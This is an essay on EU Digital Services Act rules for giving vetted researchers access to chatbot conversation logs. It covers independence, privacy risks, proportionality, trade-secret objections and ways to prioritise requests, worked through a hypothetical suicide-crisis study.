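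ACM accepts a standard statement on the EU portal, or a signed letter, as proof of independence. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, may want more. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access Supplemental Privacy Statement* mentions "documentation" of independence, which is only a hint, but an early rejection also suggests this. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content, prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election. Coimisiún na Meán rejected it in February 2026 on five of the seven conditions, partly because the team had not said enough about its independence. (This is probably the rejection that Matheson's briefing mentions.) The team reports no commercial ties, so the problem seems to have been a lack of proof rather than a conflict of interest.

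The same team failed to prove its status, although its members work full time at two Dutch universities, because the documents were not in a language that the Irish regulator accepts. ACM takes applications in Dutch or English, and Coimisiún na Meán only in English or Irish, so a Dutch employment contract can pass the initial assessment and fail the final one. In its 2025 survey report, Coimisiún na Meán had advised researchers to apply in their own country first because funding, commercial independence and research status often need assessing nationally, but it still makes the final decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi had applied before much of the official guidance came out, so later applicants may do better.

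### Seven hard cases

The entries below are predictions from the EU rules for someone requesting non-public data about a chatbot.

| Applicant | Purpose | Status | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| University team with a grant or free credits from the developer under study | Pass | Pass | Depends on the size and terms of the support |
| Professor who also advises a rival | Pass | Pass | Probably fail |
| Campaigning charity | Pass | Depends on whether it does scientific research | Pass, unless its donors have a stake |
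| Freelance journalist | Pass | Fail without an affiliation | Usually pass |
| Non-profit evaluator paid by AI companies | Pass | Pass, unless a company controls it | Probably fail |
| Start-up that will publish everything | Doubtful | Almost always fail | Fail |
| Public university that may patent the result | Doubtful | Pass | Depends on who gets the licence |

Support from developers varies widely in size and conditions. OpenAI offers some researchers $1,000 in credits, whereas a place on its Economic Research Exchange would be worth $70,000 over six months and obliges the team to coordinate publication with OpenAI. The European Commission asks applicants to report the amount, nature and duration of their funding, so a coordinator could tell these apart. It would be reasonable to refuse a team whose Exchange grant pays for the same study, but harsh to refuse one that spent some credits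 two years ago on something else. A team worried that free credits would count against it could buy its own with other money.

ACM's examples of personal ties concern the company under study, but a rival has more to gain from 200,000 ChatGPT conversations than OpenAI, which already has them. The DSA's wording is broad enough to cover ties to either. Every researcher on an application must meet the conditions, so the professor's tie to a rival could cause the whole team's request to be rejected.

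A non-profit that tests AI models for a fee would probably count as a research organisation, even if clients saw its reports first, because early access disqualifies it only when the client also has a decisive influence over it. But its staff would struggle to declare themselves independent of the companies that pay their salaries. If they were excluded, the access body would lose some of the applicants who know most about testing these systems. The non-profit could set up a team that is funded by foundation grants and takes no client work, although a coordinator might reasonably ask who decides the team's promotions.

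**Applicants outside universities.** Suppose a suicide-prevention charity runs helplines, campaigns for stricter rules on chatbots and employs three researchers. Research is not its primary goal, so it would probably not qualify under the copyright definition. However, according to *DSA Recital 97*, research organisations may include civil society organisations that conduct scientific research to support their public interest mission. Coimisiún na Meán repeats this in its guidance, so the charity has a good chance of qualifying, unlike one that only campaigns.

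ACM also expects researchers and their work to be "unbiased", a word the DSA's condition does not use. A campaigner can comply if that means using a fair method, but hardly anyone who knows the subject could if it means having no opinion about chatbots. The DSA's condition concerns only commercial interests, so a charity controlled by a government ministry could meet it. For a separate pilot programme, Coimisiún na Meán's *Civil Society Organisations Guidance* (2026) defines independence as freedom from control by government bodies as well as companies, which seems a better rule for studies of elections.

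Journalists can apply only if they have an affiliation. The Commission accepts "any other form of legal association" besides employment, so a university fellowship might be enough. The journalist could not show the logs to an editor who was not on the application, or use them for a second story. Without an affiliation, a journalist has only the DSA's route to public data, and regulators differ in how they describe who can use it. Coimisiún na Meán says unaffiliated researchers can. ACM lists affiliation with a scientific research organisation as a condition. *Artikel 40 Datenzugang für Forschende* (2025), by the Austrian coordinator KommAustria, mentions research institutions and non-profit organisations. The *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission's research service, include people at not-for-profit bodies.

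This route was enough for Democracy Reporting International in its case against X. *Data access under the DSA*, by its lawyers at Hausfeld, describes a study of bot networks and foreign interference, for which public posts are good evidence. The same route would help a journalist studying ChatGPT much less.

The start-up would not meet the status requirement unless it reinvested all its profits in scientific research, which few investors would accept. Its promise to publish everything helps less than it seems to, because staff who had read thousands of real conversations would know which requests the chatbot handles badly, in more detail than any paper could hold, and could use that knowledge in their own product. The founders might create a non-profit to make the request. If it released its results to everybody at once, the founders would get no preferential access, so it might satisfy the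 text of the definition. The preamble seems stricter, because it excludes organisations where control *could* lead to preferential access.

The psychiatrist's team might invent a better way to detect that a user is in crisis, and the university might want to patent it. Nothing in the definition of a research organisation forbids this. The team could still publish a paper that was free to read, but other people would have to pay to use the method. The team would also have to file for a European patent before publishing, which could delay the paper.

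Diabetes UK's *Commercial Collaborations Policy* (2026) suggests a way to handle this. It requires the lead applicant to come from an academic or not-for-profit health service organisation, and lets companies collaborate on conditions. The charity funds the research only if the potential benefit to people with diabetes outweighs any benefit to the company. By that standard, a university that licensed the crisis detector cheaply to every developer would pass, but one that sold an exclusive licence to a single developer probably would not.

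### Whether independence should be a strict gate

One reason for strict eligibility rules is that the data could leak to competitors. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), online platforms have been restricting access to their data to stop rival AI companies from training on it without permission. Real chat logs would be at least as useful to a rival, and a regulator would find it hard to prove that a model was trained on them.

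The Cambridge Analytica case, which Goanta and Iamnitchi mention in their account of how platforms came to share less data, shows the danger to users. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist, used a quiz app to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and his private company passed it to a political consultancy. Facebook had not vetted him as a researcher. If it had, checking his business ties might have stopped him, but checking only his institution would not have.

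The other reason is bias. The psychiatrist's team has to decide what counts as a refusal, how long to follow each user and which model versions to compare. A researcher with a stake in the answer could bias the result even if each choice were defensible. Reviewers would not easily see this in a proposal, but they can quickly apply a rule against ties.

A strict requirement would exclude a lot of good researchers, though. AI companies hand out credits and subscriptions by the thousand, and few researchers in Coimisiún na Meán's survey had full funding for their planned requests, so some teams will have only industry money. Small charities face a further obstacle because they may have no data protection, information security, data management or legal staff, whom Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to involve from the start.

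Bitkom's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf Forschungsdatengesetz* (2026) responds to a draft German law on research data. The digital industry association wants the law to cover every company that does some research, whether or not the research has an explicit public benefit. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more* describes a European Commission proposal under which commercial research could count as scientific research, and reports broad support for that part of the proposal. Neither change would by itself remove the DSA's independence condition. The copyright directive is already looser about teaching, where an institution's structure and funding "should not be the decisive factors" in deciding whether an activity is non-commercial.

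There is a strong case for strict rules on applicants' commercial ties, but a weak one for strict rules on their institutional status. A university affiliation did not make Kogan independent, and a charity may have no commercial interests. Institutional status matters mainly because an institution can sign contracts, provide secure computers and answer for a breach, which a freelance journalist usually can't. An access body could ask for these safeguards directly, and accept them from a charity or from a university that agrees to host a journalist.

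The leak argument also depends on how researchers get the data. If they work in a secure environment, a rival could learn from what they remember but could not train a model on the logs. The Commission similarly says that companies' commercial considerations should not automatically justify refusing access but may justify changing how researchers get it. But a secure environment does not prevent bias, so a body that relaxed the entry requirement would need other safeguards.

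### Disclosure, recusal and limits on use

Disclosure is the simplest safeguard, and the DSA requires applicants to disclose their funding. The public overview of an approved request contains only the topic, the company, a description of the data and the conditions of access, so the public may not learn who funded the study until the paper appears, although the regulator already knows. Adding the funding details to the overview would easily fix this. Disclosure helps readers judge a result but cannot stop a leak, so it suits small or old ties better than a current job with a rival of the company.

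If only one person on a project has a tie, that person can leave the project, and this recusal deals with both leaks and bias. Recusal works poorly when a developer funds the whole lab, or when a recused professor still decides whether the project's junior researchers keep their jobs. Coordinators can partly enforce recusal, because approved researchers may not share the data with anyone outside the application.

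Limits on use apply after approval. Under the DSA, approval covers only one project, and a researcher who took a job at a rival during the study could lose access after a hearing.

These rules cover only the data, so researchers could still use what they remember after the study ends. An access body could forbid them to use unpublished findings in a product, or to work for a competitor for a year. But it could not easily detect a breach of the first ban, and the second would be hard on a postdoctoral researcher whose contract was about to end. Such limits seem justified only for people who have read many raw conversations. Restricting the use of published results would be pointless, since every competitor could read them too.

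Recusal is the simplest answer for the co-author who advises a rival, if the others can do the work alone. If the co-author is the team's only statistician, giving up the advisory post before applying might be enough, but Coimisiún na Meán has not said how long before an application a tie must have ended.

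## Risks to users and companies, and when they justify refusal

A team with a sound study and no commercial ties can still do harm. One of the psychiatrist's colleagues might leave a laptop holding users' data on a train, or the team might read thousands of private conversations to answer a question that a table of counts could have answered. An access body has to consider the risks to users, the company and the public, and then whether a safer form of access would answer the same question.

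### What could go wrong

Hundreds of millions of people confide in chatbots about illness, legal trouble and failing relationships. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and interfaces of five services, including ChatGPT. He notes that these conversations feel private but have no protection comparable to professional secrecy. He also cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

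Removing names from a conversation does not hide who wrote it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is a midwife in a small town, has twin sons and is leaving her husband, a police officer. If the town has a dozen midwives and only one has twins, her neighbours and her husband could work out who she is. Other records make this easier. *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, a post on the technology industry association blog Project DISCO, observes that a company cannot know which other datasets a researcher holds.

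Some users would also have reason to fear the authorities. CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels office of a digital rights group, asked the European Commission to bar law enforcement from becoming vetted researchers. The final rules do not bar them. Most police forces would not count as research organisations, but a police university might.

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) reports that AI companies cite privacy when they decline to share chat logs. But all five services Christakis studied train models on consumer chats by default and reserve the right to have people read them. Some reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. These practices weaken the companies' argument but don't help the researchers much, because users who did not expect reviewers to read their messages would be unlikely to welcome researchers reading them too.

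Companies' main commercial fear is copying. Nicholas explains that competitors could use a chatbot's outputs to recreate the product far more cheaply, usually by training their own model on its answers. Rivals can already buy answers through an API, so the logs would mainly add the questions that real people ask. The risk depends on the request, since 200,000 conversations on every subject might be valuable to a rival but a few hundred about suicide would be nearly useless. Logs and documents can also reveal the hidden instructions a company gives its model, its unreleased features, and how it catches people who break its rules. CCIA Europe's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Implementation* (2024), a technology industry association's response to the draft EU rules, stresses this last risk.

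Finally, logs include answers that a chatbot's safeguards should have blocked, and a collection of those about poisons or explosives could serve as a manual. The psychiatrist's sample would probably contain descriptions of suicide methods. The company could replace those passages with a label such as "method described", since the team only needs to know that the chatbot described a method. Researchers who study why safeguards fail would need to read the original passages, but should do so somewhere that prevents copying.

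### Necessity and proportionality

Under Article 40(8)(e), reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applicants must show that their access to the data and the time frames they request are "necessary for, and proportionate to" the purposes of the research. Access is necessary if no less intrusive form of access would answer the research question, and proportionate if the answer is worth the intrusion. A study of whether people refuse help more often on Mondays might need the logs but would still be disproportionate, because the answer isn't important enough to justify reading them.

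Under the European Commission's delegated act, coordinators must check how applicants chose the data and its format, what risks they identified and how they would reduce those risks. Researchers who request personal data need their own legal basis under EU privacy law, and they can submit a data protection impact assessment to show they have considered the risks.

These checks are stricter than many academics expect. Coimisiún na Meán rejected Goanta and Iamnitchi's TikTok request partly because it found that they had not adequately justified the data and time frames, proved that the data would be secure, or explained what they would publish in view of data protection. The team had followed security practices that had satisfied research funders. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal procedure run by the whole institution. Universities that apply together may also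 need contracts that set out who is liable for a security incident.

Asking for less data is not always more proportionate. Suppose the 270 crisis conversations that a classifier might find among the psychiatrist's 200,000 are split evenly between an old and a new version of the chatbot. If about half the users refuse help, the margin of error on the difference between the versions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{135}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{135}} \approx 0.12$$

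so the team could not distinguish a real difference of less than about 12 percentage points from chance. If it expected a difference of five points, the study would expose people's conversations and probably learn nothing. A larger sample would be easier to defend, and so would one in which the company had already picked out the likely crisis conversations.

Companies' own reports can help applicants with the benefit side of the test, because a company can hardly argue that a risk it has named is too trivial to study. For example, Google's latest DSA risk assessment lists people's use of AI to think about suicide and self-harm as a new risk (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

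### One study with four forms of access

The psychiatrist could study refusals of help in at least four ways.

| Form of access | What the team receives | What it could find out | What it could not find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | All sessions of each sampled user, sent to the university | How people word a refusal, whether they return weeks later, patterns nobody expected | Whether they saw a doctor, unless they mention it |
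| Redacted sample in a secure environment | Flagged conversations and some others, without identifying details, on a server that prevents copying | How people refuse, whether the reply suited them, which flags were wrong | How many cases the classifier missed; anything that depends on the deleted details |
| Queries run by the company | Tables that answer the team's questions | How often people refuse each model version, across millions of conversations | Whether the labels are right; patterns the team did not ask about |
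| Aggregate counts | Figures the company chooses to publish | Whether the chatbot shows crisis lines more or less often than last year | Why the figure changed, or whether anyone refused |

Even full logs don't always show why a user asked for something. In Nicholas's example, someone who asks a chatbot for an email about an unpaid debt might be a fraudster or just embarrassed to ask. Similarly, a question about overdoses might come from someone in danger or from a novelist.

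Redaction can remove the information the psychiatrist needs. If the company deletes occupations, the team will not learn that the midwife has access to drugs at work, which matters a great deal in judging how much danger she is in.

Reading a sample also reveals little about the cases that the classifier missed. In the example, about 30 of the 300 relevant conversations are among some 197,700 that the classifier did not flag. If the team read 2,000 of those at random, it would probably find none. It could then conclude only that fewer than about 0.15% of the unflagged conversations were relevant, which would still allow for nearly 300 missed cases, more than the classifier had found. Sampling the conversations that the classifier almost flagged would be a better use of the same reading time.

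If the company runs the queries, the sample can be large enough. Two million conversations would contain about 3,000 relevant ones, enough to detect a difference of about four points between versions. But false flags would increase at the same rate, so the company's tables would mix 2,700 real cases with about 20,000 false ones, and the results would probably be wrong despite the large sample.

The company must also run the queries honestly. Researchers could write the code, test it on invented conversations with the same fields as the real ones, and have an auditor watch the company run it.

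Aggregate counts pose the least risk to users, but Nicholas warns that companies' transparency reports may not explain their methods clearly and may serve the company's interests. If the number of crisis-line messages halved, fewer people might be in crisis, or the chatbot might have become worse at recognising them. Small counts can also identify people. One remedy is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to make it hard to tell whether a particular person is included. At a strict setting (a privacy parameter of 0.1, with each person adding at most one to the count), the typical error is about 14, which hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of eight deaf users meaningless.

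In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) propose differential privacy, secure environments and graduated levels of trust for access to social media data. They argue that the remaining barriers are institutional, not technical. Their evidence is an audit of platforms' policies and documents, not trials of these tools on chat logs. The psychiatrist's case suggests that the technical problem is largely solved for questions that can be answered by counting, but not for those that require someone to read the chats.

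I expect a careful coordinator would refuse the full logs but approve company-run queries for the frequencies and a redacted sample, held in a secure environment, for measuring and correcting errors in the labels. If the company gave each user a random code, the team could also follow people across weeks without knowing who they were. The team would still need to read some real conversations. Researchers told Ofcom that data on individuals is essential to understanding online harms.

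### The Five Safes

Statistics offices have faced the same choice with census and tax records. In the early 2000s, the UK's Office for National Statistics developed the *Five Safes*, a framework that divides the decision into five questions.

| Element | Question | The psychiatrist's study |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Yes, if reading conversations is necessary and the results will be public |
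| Safe people | Can these researchers be trusted with it? | Named team members with privacy training and signed agreements |
| Safe settings | Does the place of access prevent misuse? | A secure environment with individual logins and no downloads |
| Safe data | How easily could someone identify a person in it? | Fairly easily, even after redaction |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results identify anyone? | Tables are low risk, but quotations are not |

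The framework is useful because strong controls on one element can make up for weakness in another. The psychiatrist's data can never be very safe, so the settings and outputs must be. The team could also offer to work in a stricter environment in exchange for lighter redaction that leaves in the midwife's occupation. Aggregate counts are safe in themselves, so it would be pointless to make the public sign an agreement before reading them.

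Under the European Commission's rules, coordinators must consider researchers' training, their plans for destroying the data and whether a secure environment is necessary. The operator of such an environment has to document that it gives each researcher a unique login, keeps records of access and provides enough computing power. Computing power matters here because using an AI model to label 200,000 conversations takes a lot of it. The company may host the environment itself, but its staff might then be able to see what the researchers search for, so a third-party host would be better for a study that could embarrass the company.

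The rules do not expressly require anyone to check results before they leave the environment, although researchers must publish with due regard for users' rights. Statistics offices can check a table by looking for small groups, but it is much harder to tell whether a sentence such as "I can't ring, he'd hear me" would identify its writer to her husband. Paraphrasing quotations would help. Someone other than the company should do the checking, because the company could remove quotations to protect itself rather than its users.

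Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that an ordinary journal article may be the wrong way to publish work on extremely sensitive data and that such research may need new forms of peer review. One option is to admit a reviewer to the secure environment, but Coimisiún na Meán would first have to change its ban on sharing data with reviewers.

### What a company can object to

OpenAI can ask for a change to a reasoned request if it does not have the data, or if access would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

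When a company says it lacks the data, the coordinator considers whether the company has supported that claim and whether the lack is permanent or temporary. The Commission's examples of acceptable reasons are that the data does not exist or that encryption prevents access. If OpenAI had deleted the conversations, the loss would be permanent and the team would have to study a later period. If OpenAI were only moving them between servers, the coordinator could set a later date for access.

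When a company objects on grounds of security or confidentiality, the coordinator must consider whether the company has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already prevent it. For example, if OpenAI objected that the logs contain its hidden instructions to the model, the coordinator could accept that these are confidential and still approve the study, with the instructions removed from the logs or in an environment that prevents copying.

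The alternative the company proposes must be "appropriate and sufficient for the purpose of the request". For example, offering monthly counts would not meet a request to OpenAI to study how people word their refusals. OpenAI could reasonably offer its own secure environment instead of a file transfer.

Neither ground mentions users' privacy by name. CCIA Europe treats user information as a kind of confidential information, which would let companies raise privacy under the second ground. The coordinator has to examine privacy anyway before issuing a request, and it can consult the data protection authority. A company would struggle to argue that privacy law forbids handing over the data, because the delegated act describes Article 40(4) as creating a legal obligation that permits the necessary processing.

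No one knows yet how strictly coordinators will apply these tests. They had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, so companies had not yet had a request to object to.

### The industry's case for wider grounds

Technology companies' associations want companies to have more say, and to have it earlier. CCIA Europe argued that companies should see and comment on the whole application, including its funding and security documents, before the coordinator decides. It wanted researchers to be employed by or enrolled at an organisation in the EU, so that someone within reach of EU law would be liable for misuse, and it wanted companies to set the rules inside secure environments. Project DISCO, writing about the UK's planned scheme, would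 let companies reject requests that might infringe trade secrets or are "simply irrelevant to online safety". It recommends starting with predefined, aggregated datasets. It warns that hostile states could pass the vetting, and that careless applicants could impose huge costs while bearing little of the expense themselves. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a related concern about "fishing expeditions", meaning broad requests with no clear research aim.

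Some of this is persuasive. Companies understand their systems better than a regulator does, and they may know that an applicant has links to a competitor. CCIA Europe's point about early advice on security also seems right, and the Commission partly accepted it. Companies publish suggested access conditions for each kind of data, which coordinators must consider but need not follow. A company can also report a researcher who no longer meets the conditions, because Article 40 lets coordinators investigate based on information from third parties.

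The fear that companies would be flooded with requests looks exaggerated so far. There were 49 applications across all the designated services in under seven months, far fewer than the 602 that researchers told Coimisiún na Meán they expected to submit within a year. Project DISCO also complains that companies in the EU must respond to difficult requests within 15 days, but that is the deadline for objecting. The coordinator sets a separate "reasonable period" for delivering the data.

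An EU address would be a poor test of trustworthiness. Aleksandr Kogan, whose quiz app supplied the data in the Cambridge Analytica case, worked at a British university when Britain was still in the EU, so he would have passed. The delegated act provides for applicants based elsewhere. It allows transfers of personal data outside the EU under privacy safeguards, and lets a coordinator take longer if it sees a risk to the EU's security. Checking applicants individually is slower than applying a rule about addresses, but it could also catch a hostile applicant inside the EU.

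Researchers mainly reply that wider grounds for refusal would return the decision to the company. When X judged requests for public data itself, for example, it turned away researchers outside the EU on data protection grounds, as Marsh and Seiling recount, though the Commission found no such restriction in the law. A power to reject "irrelevant" requests would be worse, because judging relevance is one of an access body's main jobs. OpenAI might call the psychiatrist's study irrelevant by arguing that people use ChatGPT mainly for work.

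Starting with aggregated data has a similar drawback. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the DSA never defines "data", and that platforms use this gap to limit the term to predefined, anonymised and quantified sets. Such sets suit questions the company has already thought of. Hogan Lovells reports researchers' warning that requiring very precise requests could stop them from finding risks nobody yet understands.

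Both sides will be able to reopen the argument. The Commission is taking evidence for its evaluation of the DSA until 22 January 2027, although the topics it lists do not include researchers' access (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026). In Britain, where ministers can still write the rules, an expert taskforce published its final recommendations in September 2026. It concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, and its proposals are meant to create a more secure framework for access (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026).

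### Who should judge a claim of trade secrecy

The delegated act does not define a trade secret. *EC Consultation on DSA Delegated Regulation on Data Access 2024* (2024), a response to the draft, had asked for the act to use the definition in the EU's trade secrets directive, noting that companies often use trade secrecy to refuse researchers. Under that directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

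Under this definition, a single ChatGPT conversation is hardly OpenAI's secret, because the user wrote half of it and read the rest. OpenAI has a better claim to secrecy for a collection of 200,000 conversations, because no outsider has the whole set and rivals would pay for it. Its claim is strongest for the hidden instructions and the safety classifier's settings. OpenAI should therefore have to say which fields are secret and why, instead of claiming that the whole dataset is.

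OpenAI should not rule on its own claim, however well it knows the market. The coordinator has the legal power to decide. It could ask an independent engineer to examine the disputed material in confidence and assess, for example, whether knowing a classifier's settings would help someone evade it. The company could still challenge the decision in court.

France's statistical secrecy committee has long done similar work. It examines about 750 requests a year and gives researchers access to 579 administrative sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. Researchers apply to the committee instead of to each data producer. The comparison is imperfect because the owners of administrative records rarely have competitors, but it shows that a central body can make such judgements routinely.

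A wrong ruling against the company is hard to reverse, because researchers cannot forget what they have read. The coordinator could reduce that risk by releasing only the undisputed fields until the expert or the court has decided on the rest. The psychiatrist could begin with the conversations, their dates and the model versions. It would be harder to work without the hidden instructions, which might explain why the newer chatbot gives up sooner. If OpenAI's claim to secrecy succeeded, the expert could still read the instructions and tell the team whether they mention crisis lines.

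## Ranking requests when not all can be served

Suppose ten requests pass every test but the access body can serve only four this year. The best way to rank them depends on which resource is short.

### What is scarce

An access body can run short of reviewers, engineers, secure workspaces or model credits. Each shortage has its own remedy, and some remedies make ranking unnecessary.

| Scarce resource | What one more approved request costs | What might avoid ranking |
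|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Hours of reading, which refused requests cost too | Shorter reviews for simple requests |
| Engineers who extract data | Weeks for a new extract, very little for a copy | Giving several teams the same extract |
| Places in a secure environment | One place until the project ends | A time limit on each project |
| Model credits | The price of the credits | Giving each team less than it asked for |

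Reviewers' time may run out before the capacity to serve requests does. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven organisations that run, fund or oversee shared research computers in the UK for *FAIR-Compute*, and concluded that manual peer review limits these services more than hardware does. Operators described allocation reviews that took 60 to 100 person-hours, and some services take months to get from a call for proposals to a decision. Detailed ranking would make such a shortage worse because it takes more reading than screening does.

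Credits and computing time are easier to allocate because an access body can divide them. In its 2025 round, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which allocates computing time to researchers, scaled each award of ordinary processor time by the application's score and the size of the request. Applications needed at least 2.1 out of 5 to receive an award. This minimum was low, since the average score was 3.9, and applicants who missed it could still use spare capacity.

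Chat logs are harder to divide. Halving the psychiatrist's sample of crisis conversations would raise the margin of error on the difference between two chatbot versions from about 12 percentage points to about 17. Two teams might then both get inconclusive results, so it would be better to give one the full sample and make the other wait.

### How a backlog ranks requests

The DSA sets conditions for access but no order of priority, so a coordinator cannot reject the psychiatrist's request on the grounds that another team's study is better. Ranking requests can only affect how long each applicant waits.

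Waiting times can grow quickly. Suppose eight applications arrive each month and the staff can finish five. After a year, 36 applications are waiting, and the next applicant will wait about seven months, roughly twice the 80 working days that the rules normally allow. If staff review applications in the order they arrive, they will not reach a study of an election five months away until after the vote, even though nobody judged it less important than the older requests.

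The order in which staff process applications also affects which requests are served. If they start with the easiest, requests for monthly counts will go ahead of requests for conversations. Giving priority to applicants who answer questions fastest will favour universities with legal departments over small charities, and this advantage could be large because coordinators question applicants over several rounds, as Bruns recorded.

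A queue is most likely to form in Ireland. In 2025, Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, and respondents to its survey expected to send it 317 applications in the first six months. Far fewer have arrived, but the regulators had approved none by mid-September 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose TikTok request failed, say that authorities' resources are considerably limited and warn that a poorly prepared application wastes space in "a long administrative queue".

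In its decision against X, the European Commission treated more than two months as an undue delay in handling requests for public data. Requests for non-public data need more careful checks, so coordinators can reasonably take longer. But a coordinator that exceeds its own time limit could at least publish the order in which it takes applications and how long each kind of request has waited.

### A worked example of scoring

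An access body could score requests and serve the highest-scoring first, instead of using a queue. Suppose it has three requests and time for one. Study A examines how often ChatGPT corrects its own factual mistakes, and its design is excellent. Study B examines what ChatGPT tells voters before an election, but the team is small and has few resources. Study C is the psychiatrist's. Reviewers score each study from 0 to 5 on four tests. All the scores here are invented.

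| Study | Merit | Public interest | Feasibility | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (corrections) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B (election) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C (crisis line) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

To get a total, the body multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1.

| Weights for merit, public interest, feasibility, relevance | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
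| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.0 | C |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | A |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | B |

Each study ranks first under one set of weights, although the reviewers' opinions stay the same. A beats C whenever the weights on merit and feasibility add up to more than the weight on public interest plus twice the weight on relevance. The body cannot determine from the proposals whether A should beat C. A committee of statisticians might well choose the weights that favour A, and an election regulator the ones that favour B.

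Equal weighting is also a value judgment, since it treats a point of relevance as worth as much as a point of merit. The result is fragile because one more point for A on public interest or relevance would bring it level with C, and expert reviewers often differ by that much.

A fourth study, D, also examines crisis messages and scores 5, 4, 5 and 4. It fails the independence test because its lead researcher advises a rival chatbot company. With equal weights it averages 4.5, the highest of the four, so it would get the data unless the review body treats independence as a gate and excludes D before adding up the scores.

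Making independence a fifth score would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose D scores 0 for independence and the other three score 5, while the original four tests share the remaining weight equally. D still beats C if independence carries less than about 9% of the weight. At 10%, C wins by 4.1 to 4.05, but D comes second and would still get the data if there were two places. A body that thinks a rival's adviser should never read the logs has to make independence a gate, because high scores on other tests can offset a low score for independence.

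Gates have a drawback too, since a request that narrowly fails one is refused whatever its other qualities. If feasibility were a gate with a minimum score of 3, study B would be refused, though it might be better to help its team find a secure computer. Gates suit conditions that protect other people, such as independence and data security. For feasibility, conditional approval would often be fairer than refusal.

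Choosing the weights is a political decision, so the people who make it should be identifiable. They should set the weights before they see the requests, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose weights that make a particular request win. Reviewers would then score the requests without knowing the weights, or at least without being able to change them.

### First come, first served, and fast tracks

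The simplest alternative to scoring is to serve requests in the order they arrive. This takes almost no reviewer time, and a developer or regulator cannot easily manipulate it. But it favours researchers who can complete an application fastest. Allen and Taufer (2026) point out in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that richer universities offer their researchers proposal staff, infrastructure and time away from teaching. Researchers without this support take longer to apply and so join the queue later.

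Applying early does not always help. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the day the EU portal opened, before much of the guidance existed, and were refused. Under a strict queue, a team in that position would go to the back when it reapplied. An access body could let teams keep their place if they correct a paperwork error within, say, a month. It could also treat all requests that arrive in the same month as simultaneous, which would remove the advantage of applying a few days sooner.

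A request's place in a queue also does not depend on its deadline. A fast track deals with this, but the term can mean speeding up a request either because it is small and safe or because the answer is needed soon.

Speeding up small requests is the easier of the two to justify. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a rapid-access route for shared computing, largely because full review takes so long. An access body for AI data could offer a similar route for published counts, copies of an existing extract or a small sample for trying out a method. This would help newcomers most, since they could show they can handle a little data before asking for a lot.

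Urgent requests are harder to rank because every applicant has a reason to claim urgency. When researchers ask German courts for an emergency order, judges may doubt the urgency if the applicants waited more than one or two months after learning of the problem, as Alvarado Rincón and colleagues explain. An access body could likewise ask when the team first knew about the deadline. A team that had known an election date for two years would need a good excuse for applying six weeks before the vote, but a team responding to a snap election would not.

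In the case about the Hungarian elections, the Berlin court also set 30 June 2026 as the end date for the researchers' access to X's data. A similar limit would stop an urgent project from holding a secure place long after the event that made it urgent.

Handling urgent requests first delays the others. In the example with 36 applications waiting, suppose staff finish five reviews a month and two of those are for urgent requests from outside the queue. That leaves three a month for the ordinary applicants, so the last of them waits a year instead of seven months. A body that offers an urgent track therefore needs to cap it, for instance at one review in five.

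Short deadlines also favour large teams. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million funding call for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer warn that calls like this may suit institutions that already have teams, partners and administrators. A fast track for data requests would probably have the same effect unless the application were very short.

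### Quotas and shared datasets

Some subjects will lose under almost any rule simply because few people apply to study them. In Coimisiún na Meán's survey, 42% of respondents named civic discourse, elections and public security as their main subject, and only 3% named physical and mental well-being. If an access body served 20 requests in those proportions, about eight would concern elections, and there would probably be one or none like the psychiatrist's. (The survey predates the designation of ChatGPT, which may draw more applicants interested in mental health.)

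A quota would reserve some places for each heading of systemic risk. It should apply only after the gates, so that a reserved place never goes to an unsound study. A good election study may still wait while a slightly weaker study of well-being goes ahead. That seems acceptable when reviewers cannot reliably tell which is better, but it is harder to defend when few people have applied under a heading. Unused places should go back to the general pool.

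Quotas can also spread access across regions. In 2026, the US National Science Foundation announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional AI computing hubs, limited to one award per state or region. This limit doesn't ensure that the poorest states win a hub, because hubs depend on contributions from universities, philanthropists, state and local governments and companies, and some regions can contribute far more than others.

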